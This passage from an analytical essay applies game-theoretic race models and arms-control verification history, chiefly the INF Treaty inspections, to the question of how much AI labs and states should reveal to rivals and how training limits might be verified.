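Faster news can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms can stop only once, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Their example has a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. If these are annual rates, racing leads to disaster after a year on average. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the average delay is at least 15 years.

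Now suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If news takes longer than about two years and four months on average, two rational firms could still both stop immediately. If news is faster, each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months. In this example, faster news prevents the firms from stopping together only if they put the chance of a rational rival between about 7 and 12 percent. The example is therefore a weak argument for secrecy between labs that put that chance higher.

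### What inspectors see besides the weapons

None of these models includes an inspector. In practice, someone has to collect the information and may see more than the parties agreed to show.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state can arm in secret, and the other can monitor it, attack it or arm in response. For a deal to hold, the inspected state must be open enough for its rival to catch it cheating, but not so open that the rival would rather attack it using what the inspectors have learned.

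An invented example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state that cheats gains 6 if nobody notices and loses 4 if somebody does. To deter cheating, inspectors have to catch it at least 60 percent of the time. The monitoring state values the deal at 3 more than an attack, but every 10 percentage points of detection reveal enough about the other state's defences to make an attack worth 0.4 more. It will then keep the deal only if the detection rate is at most 75 percent, so any rate from 60 to 75 percent works. If every 10 points make an attack worth 0.6 more, the limit falls to 50 percent, and no rate meets both requirements.

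In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state caught cheating would leave its rival no worse off than if there had been no deal. Temptation and distrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam also had reason to keep Iran guessing about his weapons, which would also explain the obstruction. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have shown how weak its forces were, while France insisted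 on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The powers had most success in limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

The clearest case of agreement on inspections is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side's inspectors counted missiles at declared sites, watched the other side destroy them and could return at short notice. Inspectors also monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray some departing containers, because the factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned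 SS-20. They had no right to study how the Soviets built the permitted missile.

American negotiators had demanded more openness than the Soviet Union, and at first wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere. When the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors entering sensitive sites in the United States, and the final treaty allowed inspections only at declared sites. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this behaviour.

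An earlier round of talks on these missiles had collapsed in 1983. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to the trade-off between transparency and security, which seemed severe in that round and mild in the later one. The complete ban did make inspection easier, since a single missile proved cheating and nobody had to keep a running count. But Ronald Reagan had proposed a similar ban in 1981, so the terms can't be the whole explanation. In a later book, Vaynman argues that arms control can become possible when domestic change, such as a new leader, makes a rival's behaviour uncertain. States that had expected deception may then risk a deal with intensive verification. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so this account fits the later talks at least as well as the trade-off does.

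Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that governments develop ways to check what AI hardware is doing without exposing the secrets on it. It also recommends setting up an inspection system early, even an incomplete one, so that governments can quickly close its gaps once they have the political will. The X-rays at Votkinsk suggest how the hardware checks might work, since they could show whether a container held a banned missile without giving the Americans a copy of its design. The equivalent for a data centre would be a device that reports how much computation a training run used without revealing the code or the finished model.

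### An answer for labs and an answer for states

The models and cases suggest that labs should let rivals check whether they are keeping to an agreed pace, but should be more careful about revealing exactly how capable their newest systems are. For most of a race, labs can see one another's releases and respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so detecting cheating quickly makes restraint easier to sustain. Close to the finish, labs may have time for only one more decision. The 2013 model fits that situation better, and two labs that learn they are level have a reason to drop their precautions.

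The INF inspections show that people can partly separate these kinds of information. An evaluator inside a lab could tell rivals that the lab had started a training run larger than the agreed limit while keeping the test results private. The separation would never be complete, because a lab that learns both are pacing also learns that it hasn't fallen far behind.

The cases also raise the question of who should inspect the labs, which the race models leave out. Under the INF Treaty, the rivals inspected each other. Competing labs are unlikely to accept that, because an engineer who visited to check the size of a training run could also learn how the other company trains its models. A neutral evaluator avoids this problem, but one who depends on the lab for fees, or hopes to work there, has a reason to overlook things. The Genoese dealt with a similar problem by restricting the podestà's ties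 to the people he governed.

For states, the answer depends more on what else the site is used for. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites that civilian firms own and run, because there are few military secrets to find there. By that reasoning, a data centre that trains a commercial model would be fairly easy to open to inspectors unless it also handled military work. This is awkward for the theory of deterrence by sabotage, in which Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to see inside each other's data centres. Such access would also help a rival choose what to sabotage. They may regard that as an advantage, but states have usually refused this kind of exposure.

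*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes judging a new technology by how much states can observe without permission, how well they can control the information they show, and how easily they can hide things. By these tests, states would do best to start with agreements on large data centres and chip factories, which are hard to hide, much as the powers between the world wars started with warships. Better training methods would be a poor subject for a first agreement because they are easy to hide.

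An article in War on the Rocks calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. An AI race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. The models help show why this difference matters more than, for example, the one between chips and uranium. A state that expects a small lead to settle the contest for good believes the race is highly decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy in such races. Two governments that believe this about their race might reasonably agree to verify a limit on training while keeping their best models' abilities secret.

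### Can the models fit any story?

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use show why Elster's objection still matters. Secrecy worsened the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union, while openness worsened their space race. In the late 1950s, the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 it had 40, and discovered that the Soviets had only 4. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and Dwight Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme that he had been content to let run slowly.

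The model can fit both episodes because in it information may raise or lower the danger, depending on how far apart the rivals are and how decisive the race is. If Eisenhower had ignored Sputnik, a defender of the model could have said that the gap was too wide or the race not decisive enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and infer it from how certain people were about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending far more on the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this to mean that officials had come to see the race as more decisive. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the spending even if nobody's view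 of decisiveness had changed.

Coe and Vaynman's theory is easier to prove wrong than Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. It implies that states won't accept inspections that expose too much military information, however much both sides would gain from a deal. If the United States and China opened their most secret military data centres to each other's inspectors, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Testing Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would require estimating how decisive the AI race is before seeing how labs react to news of a rival's progress.
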